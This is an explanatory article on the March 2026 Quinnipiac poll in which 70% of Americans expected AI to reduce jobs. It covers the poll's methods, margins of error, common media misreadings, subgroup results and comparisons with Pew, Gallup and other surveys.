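# The 2026 poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to cut jobs

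## What the poll asked and what people answered

In March 2026, 70% of American adults expected artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce the number of job opportunities for people. Among adults with a job, 30% were concerned that AI might make that job obsolete. Of all adults, 15% said they would be willing to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor. The figures come from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which Quinnipiac University in Connecticut runs and funds. The poll interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March and published the results on 30 March in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). News outlets widely repeated the three figures, but some outlets changed their meaning.

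### How Quinnipiac reached people

The pollsters used random digit dialling, which generates phone numbers at random and so can include unlisted ones. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*, a firm called Dynata supplies the numbers, and live interviewers, some of them students, dial each one by hand on weekday evenings between 5 and 9 and at weekends. If nobody answers, they try the number at least three times in all. Respondents can choose to be interviewed in Spanish. Most of the calls now go to cellphones. In the method sheet for its May 2026 survey, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) counted 1,184 interviews by cellphone and 132 by landline. On a landline, the interviewer asks for the adult in the household who has the next birthday, so that the person nearest the phone is not always the one chosen.

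Dialling at random produces a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts a person's chance at about 1 in 26,000 for a typical Pew survey, which draws on a panel of around 10,000 people. The same arithmetic gives about 1 in 186,000 for this poll, with 1,397 interviews and some 260 million adults. Random selection matters because it prevents respondents from choosing themselves. People who volunteer for polls, as Pew points out, are likely to be more interested in politics than the average American, and adding more volunteers does not correct that. A small sample can represent the whole population if it is selected at random. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Frequently Asked Questions* borrows a comparison from the pollster George Gallup: a spoonful is enough to know how a pot of soup tastes.

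Many people never answer pollsters' calls, and those who do differ from those who don't. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on age, education and other traits. Quinnipiac matches its samples to Census figures for sex, age, education, race and region, and sometimes also weights by party identification and past vote. Weighting raised the share of respondents with a job from 57% (800 of the 1,397 people interviewed) to 63%, probably because younger adults, who are more likely to work, were underrepresented and so counted for more.

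Another sample of 1,397 people would have given slightly different percentages, and the margin of error is the range around a poll figure that allows for this. For the full sample it is plus or minus 3.3 percentage points, so if Quinnipiac had interviewed every adult in the country, the share expecting fewer job opportunities would probably have been between 66.7% and 73.3%. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from the pollsters' professional body, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), explains that pollsters normally set the range so that it captures the true value 95 times in 100. For the 800 employed adults the margin is wider, at 4.3 points, so the true value for the 30% figure is probably between about 26% and 34%. Both margins include the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate.

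The margin of error covers only chance in who was selected. Awkward wording, or a respondent's wish to sound sensible to a live interviewer, can also shift answers, and nobody can calculate by how much.

The share of adults who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in the 2026 poll. That is a rise of 14 percentage points (the difference between the two percentages), or 25% of the earlier figure. *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete*, in the magazine Government Technology, incorrectly called it a "14 percent increase". Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) made the same mistake with another question, describing a rise from 44% to 55% as an 11% increase when it was also 25%.

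### The three questions

The job questions came late in a long interview. The first fifteen questions were about President Trump, the two parties, the war with Iran and household finances, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *More Voters Think War With Iran Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) reports their results separately. Interviewers then described AI as technology that lets computers do things people typically do, such as creating text and images and making decisions. Before asking about jobs, they asked how excited and how concerned people were about AI, whether it would do more harm than good, and whether government was regulating it enough. Earlier questions can affect later answers, but everyone heard much the same sequence, so the results cannot show whether that happened here.

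Interviewers asked whether advances in AI are likely to decrease job opportunities for people, increase them, or not make much of a difference. Seventy percent chose a decrease, 7% an increase and 18% not much of a difference. The other 5% did not know or gave no answer. A person's answer to this question is their job-market expectation, meaning their view of how AI will affect the number of jobs in the country.

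The question doesn't specify when the change would happen or how large it would be. People thinking of next year and people thinking of 2050 could give the same answer, as could people who expect slightly fewer vacancies and people who expect mass unemployment. "Job opportunities" may also make people think of openings for job seekers more than total employment.

Interviewers next asked whether respondents were employed in any capacity. They asked only those who said yes about own-job concern, meaning how concerned they were that AI may make their job obsolete. Ten percent were very concerned, 20% somewhat concerned, 21% not so concerned and 48% not concerned at all. Unlike the job-market question, this one measures a feeling on a four-point scale, so the 70% who expected fewer jobs and the 30% who were very or somewhat concerned are not directly comparable. The answers also don't show how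 likely workers think they are to lose their jobs to AI. A worker who puts the risk at one in ten but has a mortgage may be very concerned, while one who is sure AI will eliminate the job, but only a year after they retire, may not be concerned at all.

The supervisor question again went to all adults, including the 37% without a job. Interviewers asked whether they would be willing or unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor, one that assigned their tasks and set their schedule. Fifteen percent were willing, 80% were unwilling and 5% gave no opinion. Interviewers didn't mention pay, who could dismiss the worker, or whether a human manager would hear complaints, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about these details.

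### Three common misreadings

The 70% figure measures what people thought likely, but several reports presented it as a measure of fear. The technology site TechSpot wrote that 70% of people "are worried" about the effect on job opportunities, and Bloomberg Law reported that growing majorities said they feared AI would take their jobs. Many respondents no doubt dislike the prospect of fewer jobs, but a retired person can expect it without worrying, and an enthusiast for automation might even welcome it. A separate question asked about concern over AI in general, without mentioning work, and 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned.

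A poll that does measure concern about jobs has added to the confusion, because it produced the same number from a different question and a different population. In June 2026, Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 registered voters for the news service The Center Square, and about 70% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace their jobs, as The Center Square (2026) reported in *Poll*.

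The 30% often loses its denominator. TechSpot's opening line gave it as a share of the survey's participants, and Government Technology offered "30 percent" as the answer to how many Americans are worried about their jobs. It is a share of employed adults. Since 63% of adults have a job, the people concerned for their own job make up about 19% of all adults, or nearly one in five. (A trend sheet from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) prints the employed share as 67%, but next to 37% not employed. The two add up to 104%, so the 67 looks like a misprint.)

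The 30% also includes people with different levels of concern. Only a third of it, 10% of employed adults, was very concerned. The rest were "somewhat" concerned, which could mean anything from a recurring worry to slight unease about something in the news. Almost five times as many people were not concerned at all as were very concerned. Earlier in the same interview, registered voters heard a list of eleven personal financial concerns and were asked for their biggest. Healthcare costs were named by 21%, and loss of a job, from whatever cause, by 4%. Some of those voters had no job to lose, and others may have worried about losing one but worried more about something else. Still, unemployment was not a leading concern for many voters in March 2026.

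### Who gave which answer

The table shows the two job questions side by side. The own-job column adds the percentages who were very concerned and somewhat concerned, in that order. The published figures are rounded, so a sum can be off by one percentage point.

| Group | Expect fewer job opportunities (all adults) | Concerned for own job (employed adults) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 30% (10 + 20) |
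| Gen Z (born 1997–2008) | 81% | 26% (7 + 19) |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 71% | 34% (15 + 19) |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 67% | 25% (7 + 18) |
| Baby Boomers (1946–1964) | 66% | 35% (10 + 25) |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 57% | no figure published |
| Republicans | 61% | 26% (8 + 18) |
| Democrats | 78% | 24% (5 + 19) |
| Independents | 73% | 34% (14 + 20) |
| Men | 65% | 23% (9 + 14) |
| Women | 74% | 39% (11 + 28) |
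| White-collar workers | 71% | 32% (9 + 23) |
| Blue-collar workers | 73% | 22% (9 + 13) |

These groups are much smaller than the full sample, so their margins of error are wider. AAPOR gives the example of 200 people within a larger survey, whose answers have a margin of about 7 points. A difference of three or four points between two rows of the table is therefore not evidence that the groups differ.

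Younger generations were more likely to expect AI to shrink the job market, with the share rising from 57% of the Silent Generation to 81% of Gen Z, who were in their late teens and twenties at the time. The share expecting an increase in jobs fell from 13% of the Silent Generation to 4% of Gen Z. Workers' concern about their own jobs did not follow this pattern. Employed members of Gen Z were no more worried about their own jobs than those of Gen X, and 53% of employed Gen Z members were not concerned at all.

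Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to expect fewer job opportunities, but employed Democrats and employed Republicans were about equally concerned for their own jobs. Employed independents were the most likely to be concerned. Views of AI and the national job market seem to have become somewhat partisan in a way that people's views of their own jobs have not, though a single poll isn't enough to establish this.

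Women were more pessimistic than men on both questions, and the gap was larger when people were asked about their own jobs. Among employed people, 39% of women were concerned, compared with 23% of men. Nearly all of that difference came from those who said they were "somewhat concerned" (28% of women and 14% of men), since 11% of women and 9% of men were very concerned.

White-collar and blue-collar workers gave almost the same answer about the job market but differed about their own jobs. Among white-collar workers, 32% were concerned about their own jobs, compared with 22% of blue-collar workers. In both groups 9% were very concerned, but 60% of blue-collar workers were not concerned at all, compared with 41% of white-collar workers. Respondents classified their own work, and a quarter of those employed chose "something else". The published tables have no column for that group.

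### Use, trust and regulation

Most respondents had tried AI. Fifty-one percent had used it to research a topic they were curious about, 28% to write something and 27% to analyse data, while 27% said without prompting that they had never used AI tools. Among the employed, 32% were using AI to help them do their job. White-collar workers were more likely to do so than blue-collar workers (49% compared with 18%), and they were also more concerned about AI.

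Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, concluded from the generational figures that AI fluency and optimism are moving in opposite directions, since younger Americans know the tools best and are the least optimistic about the labour market. The breakdown by income does not fit that very well. In households earning more than $200,000 a year, 62% of workers used AI on the job, compared with 11% in households earning less than $50,000. Yet the richer group was less pessimistic about both the job market (63% against 72%) and their own jobs (21% against 30%). And Gen Z, despite its familiarity with the tools, used them at work less than any other generation in the table, at 21%. Young people's pessimism may have more to do with their position in the labour market than with what they know about AI.

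People used AI without trusting it much. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 76% said only some of the time or hardly ever. Fifty-five percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Views were more negative on education, at 64% to 27%, and almost evenly split on health care, at 45% to 43%. Pessimism about jobs was part of a generally negative view of AI, although more people expected it to reduce job opportunities than expected it to do more harm than good in their own daily lives.

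Seventy-four percent, including 59% of Republicans, said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Opinion had changed little six months later. In a second Quinnipiac University Poll survey with the same main title, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

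## How precise the figures are

Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 people, but its results are about as precise as those of a simple random sample of 880. That loss of precision is normal for a weighted poll and too small to cast doubt on the main findings. It matters more for changes since earlier surveys and for figures for a single generation or party.

### The design effect

In a simple random sample, everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, so the margin of error depends mainly on how many people took part. ABC News gives the standard formula in its polling standards, which divides 0.25 by the sample size, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96. The 0.25 is 0.5 times 0.5 and represents an evenly split public, for which sampling error is largest. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For 1,397 people the formula gives 2.6 percentage points, but Quinnipiac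 reported 3.3.

The design effect accounts for the difference between the reported margin of 3.3 points and the 2.6 points the formula gives for a simple random sample. It is a ratio of variances, and variance grows with the square of the margin, so the design effect is (3.3/2.6)², or about 1.6. Dividing the 1,397 interviews by it gives an effective sample size of about 880, which is the number of people in a simple random sample with the same margin. For the 800 employed adults, the formula gives 3.5 points and the reported margin is 4.3, which implies a design effect of about 1.5 and an effective sample of about 520.

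Weighting reduces precision because it lets some people's answers count more than others'. If 50 of 100 respondents count once and the other 50 count three times, the second group supplies three-quarters of the total, so a few unusual people in it can shift the result noticeably. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 200 squared divided by 500, or 80 people. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) weighted its May 2026 sample to match the Census on age, education and other traits, and also adjusted for whether households had a landline, a cellphone or both.

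Other pollsters' surveys lose as much precision or more. Marist Poll (2025) reported a design effect of 1.68 for a survey of 1,439 adults. AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 1,150 adults on the same five days as Quinnipiac. It reported a margin of error of 4.0 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.9.

The published margin of 3.3 points applies to results near 50% and is slightly too wide for the poll's best-known figures. At 70%, the margin is 3.0 points, for a range of 67% to 73%. The range for the 30% figure stays at about 26% to 34%, and the range for the 15% willing to have an AI supervisor is roughly 13% to 17%.

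### Changes since 2023

Quinnipiac had asked the job-market question once before, in April 2025, and the own-job question twice, in May 2023 and April 2025. Telling whether the answers really changed requires the margins of error for both surveys in each comparison, and the older margins need correcting first.

For its April 2025 survey, Quinnipiac University Poll reported margins of error of 2.5 points for 1,562 adults and 3.3 points for the 867 who were employed. Those margins don't account for the design effect, so they make the survey look more precise than it was. A method statement for the same survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025) gives the margin for registered voters as 2.6 points without the design effect and 3.4 with it, which implies a design effect of 1.7. Applying that to the other two groups raises the margin to 3.2 points for all adults and 4.3 for employed adults.

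The May 2023 survey requires more guesswork. *From the Q poll*, a reprint of the press release on the local website Only in Bridgeport, gives a sample of 1,819 adults and a margin of error of 2.3 points, again without the design effect. It doesn't give the number of employed adults, but a later trend sheet puts their weighted share in 2023 at 64% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In both later surveys, employed adults made up a smaller share of the interviews than of the weighted sample, so the 2023 survey probably included about 1,050 of them. The calculations below use that number and a design effect of 1.7.

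(The same sheet's 67% for March 2026 is almost certainly a misprint for 63%. With 68% of men and 58% of women in work, a total of 67% would require about nine men for every woman.)

The margin of error for a change between two results is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For the job-market question, margins of 3.2 and 3.0 points combine to 4.4. A change larger than its margin is statistically significant, meaning that chance in who was selected would rarely produce it alone.

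| Change | Size (points) | Margin (points) | Probable range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect fewer job opportunities, April 2025 to March 2026 | +14 | ±4.4 | +9.6 to +18.4 |
| Concerned for own job, May 2023 to April 2025 | −3 | ±4.9 | −7.9 to +1.9 |
| Concerned for own job, April 2025 to March 2026 | +9 | ±5.3 | +3.7 to +14.3 |
| Concerned for own job, May 2023 to March 2026 | +6 | ±5.2 | +0.8 to +11.2 |

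The rise in job-market pessimism is far too large to be explained by sampling error. The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 10 points among Republicans, 13 among Democrats and 16 among independents. Overall, the shares expecting more jobs and expecting little difference each fell by 6 points. Without a 2023 result, though, Quinnipiac's surveys can't show whether April 2025 was a typical starting point.

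People's concern about their own jobs has risen less since May 2023 than since April 2025. Most reports, including Government Technology's, compared the 30% only with the 21% of April 2025, a rise of 9 points. The rise from the 24% of May 2023 is 6 points over almost three years, which only just exceeds the margin of error for that change. Because the published figures are rounded, the rise in the samples may have been as small as 5 points, from 24.5% to 29.5%, which would not be significant.

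The dip between 2023 and 2025 is well within the margin of error, and Quinnipiac called the 2025 result essentially unchanged. The 21% in 2025 may have been low by chance, in which case the 9-point rise overstates the later increase. Combining the two earlier surveys gives a starting point of about 23% and a rise of 7 points, with a margin of 4.6, which is probably the best single estimate. Concern among workers did increase, but the rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 points. The share who were *very* concerned was 8% in 2023, 6% in 2025 and 10% in 2026, and the difference between 2023 and 2026 is within the margin.

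Quinnipiac's procedures also changed between surveys. In April 2025 it interviewed only in English and did not weight by party or past vote. By May 2026 respondents could choose Spanish, and Quinnipiac weighted by party identification and 2024 presidential vote. If the March 2026 poll used the newer procedures, they could account for part of the 14-point rise since 2025, but not a large part. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to expect fewer jobs, so replacing Republicans with Democrats in 5% of the sample would raise the total by less than one point. Even if everyone interviewed in Spanish expected fewer jobs and nobody else had changed their mind since 2025, they would have to make up almost a third of the sample to produce the rise.

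### Generations and parties

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a group a quarter the size of the full sample has twice the margin. In AP-NORC's March survey, the margin was 4.0 points for all 1,150 adults, 6.7 for the 377 Republicans and 8.8 for the 239 independents and others. Quinnipiac supplies subgroup margins only on request, and its release doesn't give the number of people in each generation.

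The poll probably can't establish whether employed baby boomers were more worried about their own jobs than employed members of Gen Z. In March 2026, 35% of the boomers and 26% of the Gen Z workers were concerned. If each group had 150 people, the 9-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the two groups could easily have been equally concerned, or Gen Z slightly more so. Each group would need about 300 people for a 9-point gap to be statistically significant. Together they would then fill three-quarters of the employed sample, leaving a quarter for Millennials and Gen X, who make up most of the workforce.

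Changes within a generation are just as uncertain. Own-job concern rose from 19% to 26% among employed Gen Z and from 18% to 35% among employed boomers. If each group had 150 people in each year, both changes would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The 7-point Gen Z increase could then be due to chance. The boomers' 17-point increase would be statistically significant, but its true size could be anywhere from about 5 to 29 points. It is also the largest change for any generation, and the largest of several uncertain changes is usually partly due to chance. The groups also changed during the year, as some boomers retired and more members of Gen Z turned 18.

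Party results show the same instability. Between the two surveys, the share of workers concerned about their own jobs rose by 10 points among Republicans and 16 among independents, but fell by 7 among Democrats, from 31% to 24%. The fall could be real, but it is hard to think of a reason why Democrats alone would have become less worried about their own jobs while growing much more pessimistic about the job market. Each survey included around 200 employed Democrats, so a 7-point change is within the margin of error.

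### What the margin leaves out

All these calculations assume that, after weighting, the people who answered were like those who didn't. Pollsters can't check this directly, and most people don't take part. Quinnipiac's method statements for April 2025 and May 2026 list interviews and call attempts but no response rate. AP-NORC (2025), which draws its samples from a standing panel that NORC recruits at random, shows how low such rates can be. About 26% of households approached had joined the panel, 78% of those had stayed in it, and 14% of the members invited to a survey in May 2025 completed it. Multiplied together, these give a response rate of 2.8%. Nearly all of those respondents answered online, and they were paid a little, so the rate for a telephone poll could be higher or lower.

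When so few people respond to a poll, the true figure depends almost entirely on those who don't. If 3% of the public responds and 70% of them expect fewer jobs, but only 64% of the other 97% do, the true figure is about 64%, well outside the range of 67% to 73%. More interviews would not correct this error. Weighting removes the part that comes from age, education and the other traits it covers, but not the part that comes from differences between people of the same age and education who answer the phone and those who don't.

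The Quinnipiac University Poll tries to limit non-response by showing its name on caller ID and leaving messages. People who work evening shifts are still harder to reach, although weekend calls partly make up for this. The effect of non-response on the AI results is hard to guess. People who distrust strangers on the phone may also distrust AI, in which case the poll would understate pessimism. But technology enthusiasts may be better at screening calls, which would make the poll overstate it. An error of the same size in 2025 and 2026 would distort both figures but not the change between them, so the 14-point rise is more reliable than the 70% figure.

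Question order is another possible source of error. Fox News (2026) warns in the notes to its own polling that the wording and order of questions can influence results. In March 2026, Quinnipiac's interviewers asked 13 other questions about AI before the one about job opportunities, and several of them invited criticism. About three-quarters of respondents had just said that businesses were not transparent enough about using AI, and about as many had said that government was not regulating it enough. Someone who has just spent several minutes criticizing AI may be more likely to predict that it will reduce the number of jobs. Quinnipiac could have measured this effect by asking a random half of the sample the jobs question first, but its release shows a single order.

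Question order is less likely to explain the rise since 2025, because the jobs question in April 2025 also came after questions on harm, transparency and regulation. One of those questions was more favorable to AI, asking about medical advances, where 59% expected more good than harm, while the 2026 poll asked about health care. But the 2025 poll also included four questions on whether people would be comfortable with AI screening job applications, loan applications and insurance claims, or helping police identify suspects. Majorities were uncomfortable with the first three. The comparison with 2023 is weaker. The May 2023 release reported only two questions on AI, in a survey mostly about the presidential race and other politics, so workers then may have reached the question about their own jobs without a long discussion of AI. Some of the 6-point rise since 2023 could come from that difference.

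Respondents were talking to a person, and some may not have wanted to admit to a stranger that a computer program might replace them, which would lower the 30% figure. The job-market question is less personal, so the 70% is probably less affected. Other pollsters now rely much less on interviewers. In early March 2026, Marist Poll (2026) reached only 208 of its 1,591 respondents through live calls and the rest by text or online.

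An online survey provides a rough check on whether interviewers influenced people's answers. In May 2023, Quinnipiac's callers found 24% of workers concerned about their jobs. That same month, an online survey by SurveyMonkey (2023) for the broadcaster CNBC also found 24% worried that AI would soon make their job obsolete. If people had been hiding their concern from interviewers, the online figure should have been higher. But SurveyMonkey's question included the word "soon", which probably lowered its figure, and the two surveys recruited people differently, so the match could be partly a coincidence.

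## What other polls find

Quinnipiac's result on the job market is typical. In seven other national polls between July 2025 and October 2026, majorities of 58% to 83% gave the pessimistic answer when asked how AI would affect jobs. Differences in wording probably explain much of that range. The pessimistic share rose 14 percentage points in Quinnipiac's surveys between 2025 and 2026, and none of the other pollsters that had asked the question before found as large a rise.

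### Pew and Gallup

The closest match comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. From 22 to 28 June 2026, it asked 3,488 adults whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% said fewer, 5% said more, 10% expected not much difference and 14% were not sure.

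Pew surveyed people differently from Quinnipiac. Most respondents answered online and some by telephone, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). They belonged to a standing panel. Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that such panels recruit members at random, mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses. Both polls therefore used probability samples, but most of Pew's respondents answered without an interviewer. Pew also varied whether "more jobs" or "fewer jobs" came first, so that the order would not favor either answer.

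In August 2024, 64% expected fewer jobs. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the 2024 margin was similar, the margin for the change is about 2.5 points, well below the 7-point rise. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, while "not much difference" fell from 14% to 10% and "not sure" from 16% to 14%. Since so few people had expected more jobs in 2024, most of the new pessimists had probably expected little change or been unsure.

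Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University found a higher figure. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 79% of Americans think AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years, up from 73% in 2025. This survey also used a randomly recruited panel, and 3,270 adults answered online from 4 to 11 May, according to Roser.

Gallup's series is the most useful check on how new this pessimism is, because it goes back to May 2023. Marken and Nicola's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* reported that 75% of 5,458 adults expected a decrease in jobs that month, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while 19% expected no effect and 6% an increase. The share expecting a decrease was still 75% in 2024 and had risen only 4 points by 2026. With a design effect of 1.7, similar to those of comparable surveys, the margin of error for that change is about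 2.4 points. The increase is probably real, but most of the people who expected job losses in 2026 would also have expected them in 2023.

### Other polls

Two polls used the panel of the research company YouGov, whose members sign themselves up. In a survey from 13 to 15 May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 65% of respondents expected AI to decrease the number of jobs available in the country. A February poll by YouGov (2026) and *The Economist* found 63%.

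The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked more broadly what type of impact AI would have on "employment and jobs" over the next 10 years. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 58% of respondents expected a negative impact, including 32% who expected a very negative one, and 12% expected a positive one.

Other pollsters asked whether AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates. In July 2025, 67% of respondents thought it would, according to Marist Poll's *AI Use, September 2025* (2025). *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), published in October 2026 by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, put the figure at 83%.

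Two other polls measured slightly different things. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) describes a survey of how concerned people were, conducted for the news agency Reuters. The polling company CivicScience tracks how people respond to the statement that AI will create more jobs. Berkowitz (2026) published the company's October results for the news site Axios in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*.

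The table lists all of them in order of date. A dash means that the pollster published the result without a time horizon.

| Poll | Dates | Sample and mode | Horizon | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marist Poll | 17–21 July 2025 | 1,542 adults | – | Eliminates more jobs than it creates 67%; the alternative was "creates more" |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 13–18 Aug 2025 | 4,446 adults, online | – | Concerned 71%, not concerned 28% |
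| YouGov | 13–16 Feb 2026 | US adults, online volunteer panel | – | Decrease 63%, no effect 12%, increase 7% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 Mar 2026 | 1,397 adults, telephone | – | Decrease 70%, not much difference 18%, increase 7%, no answer 5% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May 2026 | 3,270 adults, online random panel | 10 years | Decrease 79%; the alternatives were "no effect" and "increase" |
| CBS News | 13–15 May 2026 | 2,064 adults, online volunteer panel | – | Decrease 65%, increase 18%, no effect 17% |
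| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults, online random panel | 10 years | Negative 58%, equal 23%, positive 12%, not sure 7% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults, random panel, mostly online | 20 years | Fewer 71%, not much difference 10%, more 5%, not sure 14% |
| CivicScience (Berkowitz) | 1–26 Oct 2026 | Over 7,300 adults, online | – | "Create more jobs": positive minus negative responses, −30.4 points |
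| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Published 13 Oct 2026 | US adults | – | Eliminates more jobs than it creates 83% |

### How wording changes the result

The Quinnipiac and Pew figures differ by only one point, partly by coincidence. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 14% chose it. Quinnipiac's interviewers did not offer it, and only 5% of respondents gave none of the three answers. Among people who chose an answer about jobs, 83% in Pew's survey expected fewer, compared with 74% in Quinnipiac's. Pew's 20-year horizon may have raised its figure while the "not sure" option lowered it.

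Leaving out the undecided works only if they would otherwise have answered like everyone else, though, and the two YouGov polls suggest that they might not. In February, YouGov's three published answers added up to 82%, so 18% presumably weren't sure. In May, the three answers in the CBS News poll added up to 100%. "Decrease" was only 2 points higher than in February, but "no effect" was 5 points higher and "increase" 11 points higher. The polls were three months apart and used different samples, so this is weak evidence. Still, if people without a firm opinion mostly choose the milder answers when they have to pick one, a poll that omits "not sure" does not exaggerate pessimism by much and may exaggerate optimism.

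Offering a middle answer makes a bigger difference. Roser compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In Gallup's survey, 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 39% said it does more harm. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more harm and more good in their daily lives, and 55% chose harm. Annenberg's is the only jobs question with a true middle answer, an "equal" impact, and it has the lowest pessimistic share. "Equal" is also broader than "not much difference", because someone who expects AI to destroy ten million jobs and create ten million others could easily choose "equal" but might hesitate to say "not much difference".

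The effect of the time horizon is harder to guess, because over a longer period AI could eliminate more jobs but the economy also has more time to create new ones. Gallup found more pessimism over 10 years than Pew did over 20. This may be because Gallup had no "not sure" option, since its three answers in 2023 added up to 100%. That is a simpler explanation than people expecting early job losses to reverse later. To isolate the horizon's effect, a pollster would have to ask random halves of one sample about different periods, and none of these results comes from such a test.

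Polls that asked about the balance between jobs lost and jobs created also produced very different figures. The 83% in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey is 16 points above Marist Poll's 67%. A change of opinion over the 15 months between them could explain part of the gap. But no series that repeated the same question moved that much, so differences in the samples or the surrounding questions probably explain some of it. The center's survey, for instance, also asked about low pay and the loss of purpose.

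The Reuters/Ipsos poll measured concern rather than expectation, so the match between its 71% and Pew's figure doesn't mean much. It asked about AI putting "too many people out of work permanently", which is a worse outcome than a decline in vacancies. HCAMag's *AI sparks job loss concerns in US, poll shows* dropped the word "permanently", reporting concern that "too many people will lose jobs". *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) reported that job loss ranked second among the worries in that poll, behind political chaos. CBS polling in September 2026, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also found Americans concerned that AI may take jobs, and optimistic about scientific advances.

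The CivicScience result is much milder than the others. Subtracting pessimists from optimists gives −63 points for Quinnipiac and −66 for Pew, about twice as negative as CivicScience's −30.4. CivicScience's index uses statements, and people have some tendency to agree with any statement in a poll, which would raise the score of an optimistic one like "create more jobs". Berkowitz notes that the index's statement about faster economic growth scored much higher, at +10. Annenberg found a similar contrast, with 38% expecting a negative impact on the economy in its February–March survey and 58% expecting a negative impact on jobs in the summer. Many Americans seem to expect the economy to do reasonably well from AI while employing fewer people.

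### When expectations changed

Most of the rise in general concern about AI happened within a few months. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% of adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By August 2023 the figure was 52%, and after small dips it was 52% again in June 2026. The share expecting job losses rose by 7 points in Pew's surveys between 2024 and 2026, while general concern barely moved.

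Concern about AI and the expectation that it will cut jobs can move separately, most clearly among people aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park report that the share of this group who were mainly concerned about AI fell from 56% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72%. That rise is too small to be sure of in a single age group, but the share expecting fewer jobs certainly didn't fall along with concern.

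Quinnipiac's 2026 figure of 70% is in line with other polls, but its 2025 figure of 56% looks low. Gallup found 73% in May 2025, a month after Quinnipiac's survey, and Marist Poll found 67% in July. Pew had already found 64% in August 2024. Quinnipiac's 2025 margin of error of 3.2 points accounts for only part of these gaps, and differences in wording may account for the rest. Gallup and Marist didn't let people answer "not sure". Quinnipiac's question also doesn't give a time frame, so people may have used to answer it with the next few years in mind, and more of them may now expect losses within that time.

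If that last explanation is right, we would expect a rise in other polls that give no time horizon, but YouGov found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026. However, its first survey came five months after Quinnipiac's, so opinion could already have moved. The best-supported estimate for the country is a rise of 6 or 7 points, since Gallup found a rise of 6 points over one year and Pew found 7 over almost two. If Gallup's timing is right, most of the rise happened after May 2025. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) describes a separate Gallup survey in which the share of workers worried about their own jobs rose 7 points to 27% over roughly the same period.

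### Young adults and other groups

Adults under 30 changed their minds more than anyone else in Pew's surveys. The table sets their answers beside those of all adults.

| Question | Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (McClain and Park) | Under 30 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| | All adults | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (McClain and Park) | Under 30 | – | 61% | – | 73% |
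| | All adults | – | 64% | – | 71% |
| AI will reduce jobs over 10 years (Gallup; Marken and Nicola) | Under 30 | about 67% | – | 62% | 75% |
| | All adults | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |

Young adults were the least worried age group in 2023 and 2024, but by 2026 they were about as worried as most older groups. General concern among all adults stayed flat over the period, but people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned while young adults became more concerned. The share of under-30s expecting job losses rose by 12 points in two years in Pew's surveys and by 13 points in one year in Gallup's. Gallup also found that the share of under-30s expecting AI to increase the number of jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

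The 13-point rise among under-30s in Gallup's series between 2025 and 2026 should be read with some caution, because 2025 was a low point. About two-thirds of under-30s expected job losses in 2023, so the rise over three years is about 8 points. The share also rose among people aged 45 to 59, from 75% in 2025 to 84% in 2026, which made them considerably more pessimistic than the young.

The polls differ on whether the young are now more pessimistic than other people. Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation in Quinnipiac's poll, at 81%. In Annenberg's survey, 69% of under-30s expected a negative impact on jobs, more than in any other age group. The young were close to the average in Pew's and Gallup's surveys. In the CBS News poll they were the least pessimistic group, with 57% expecting a decrease and 21% an increase.

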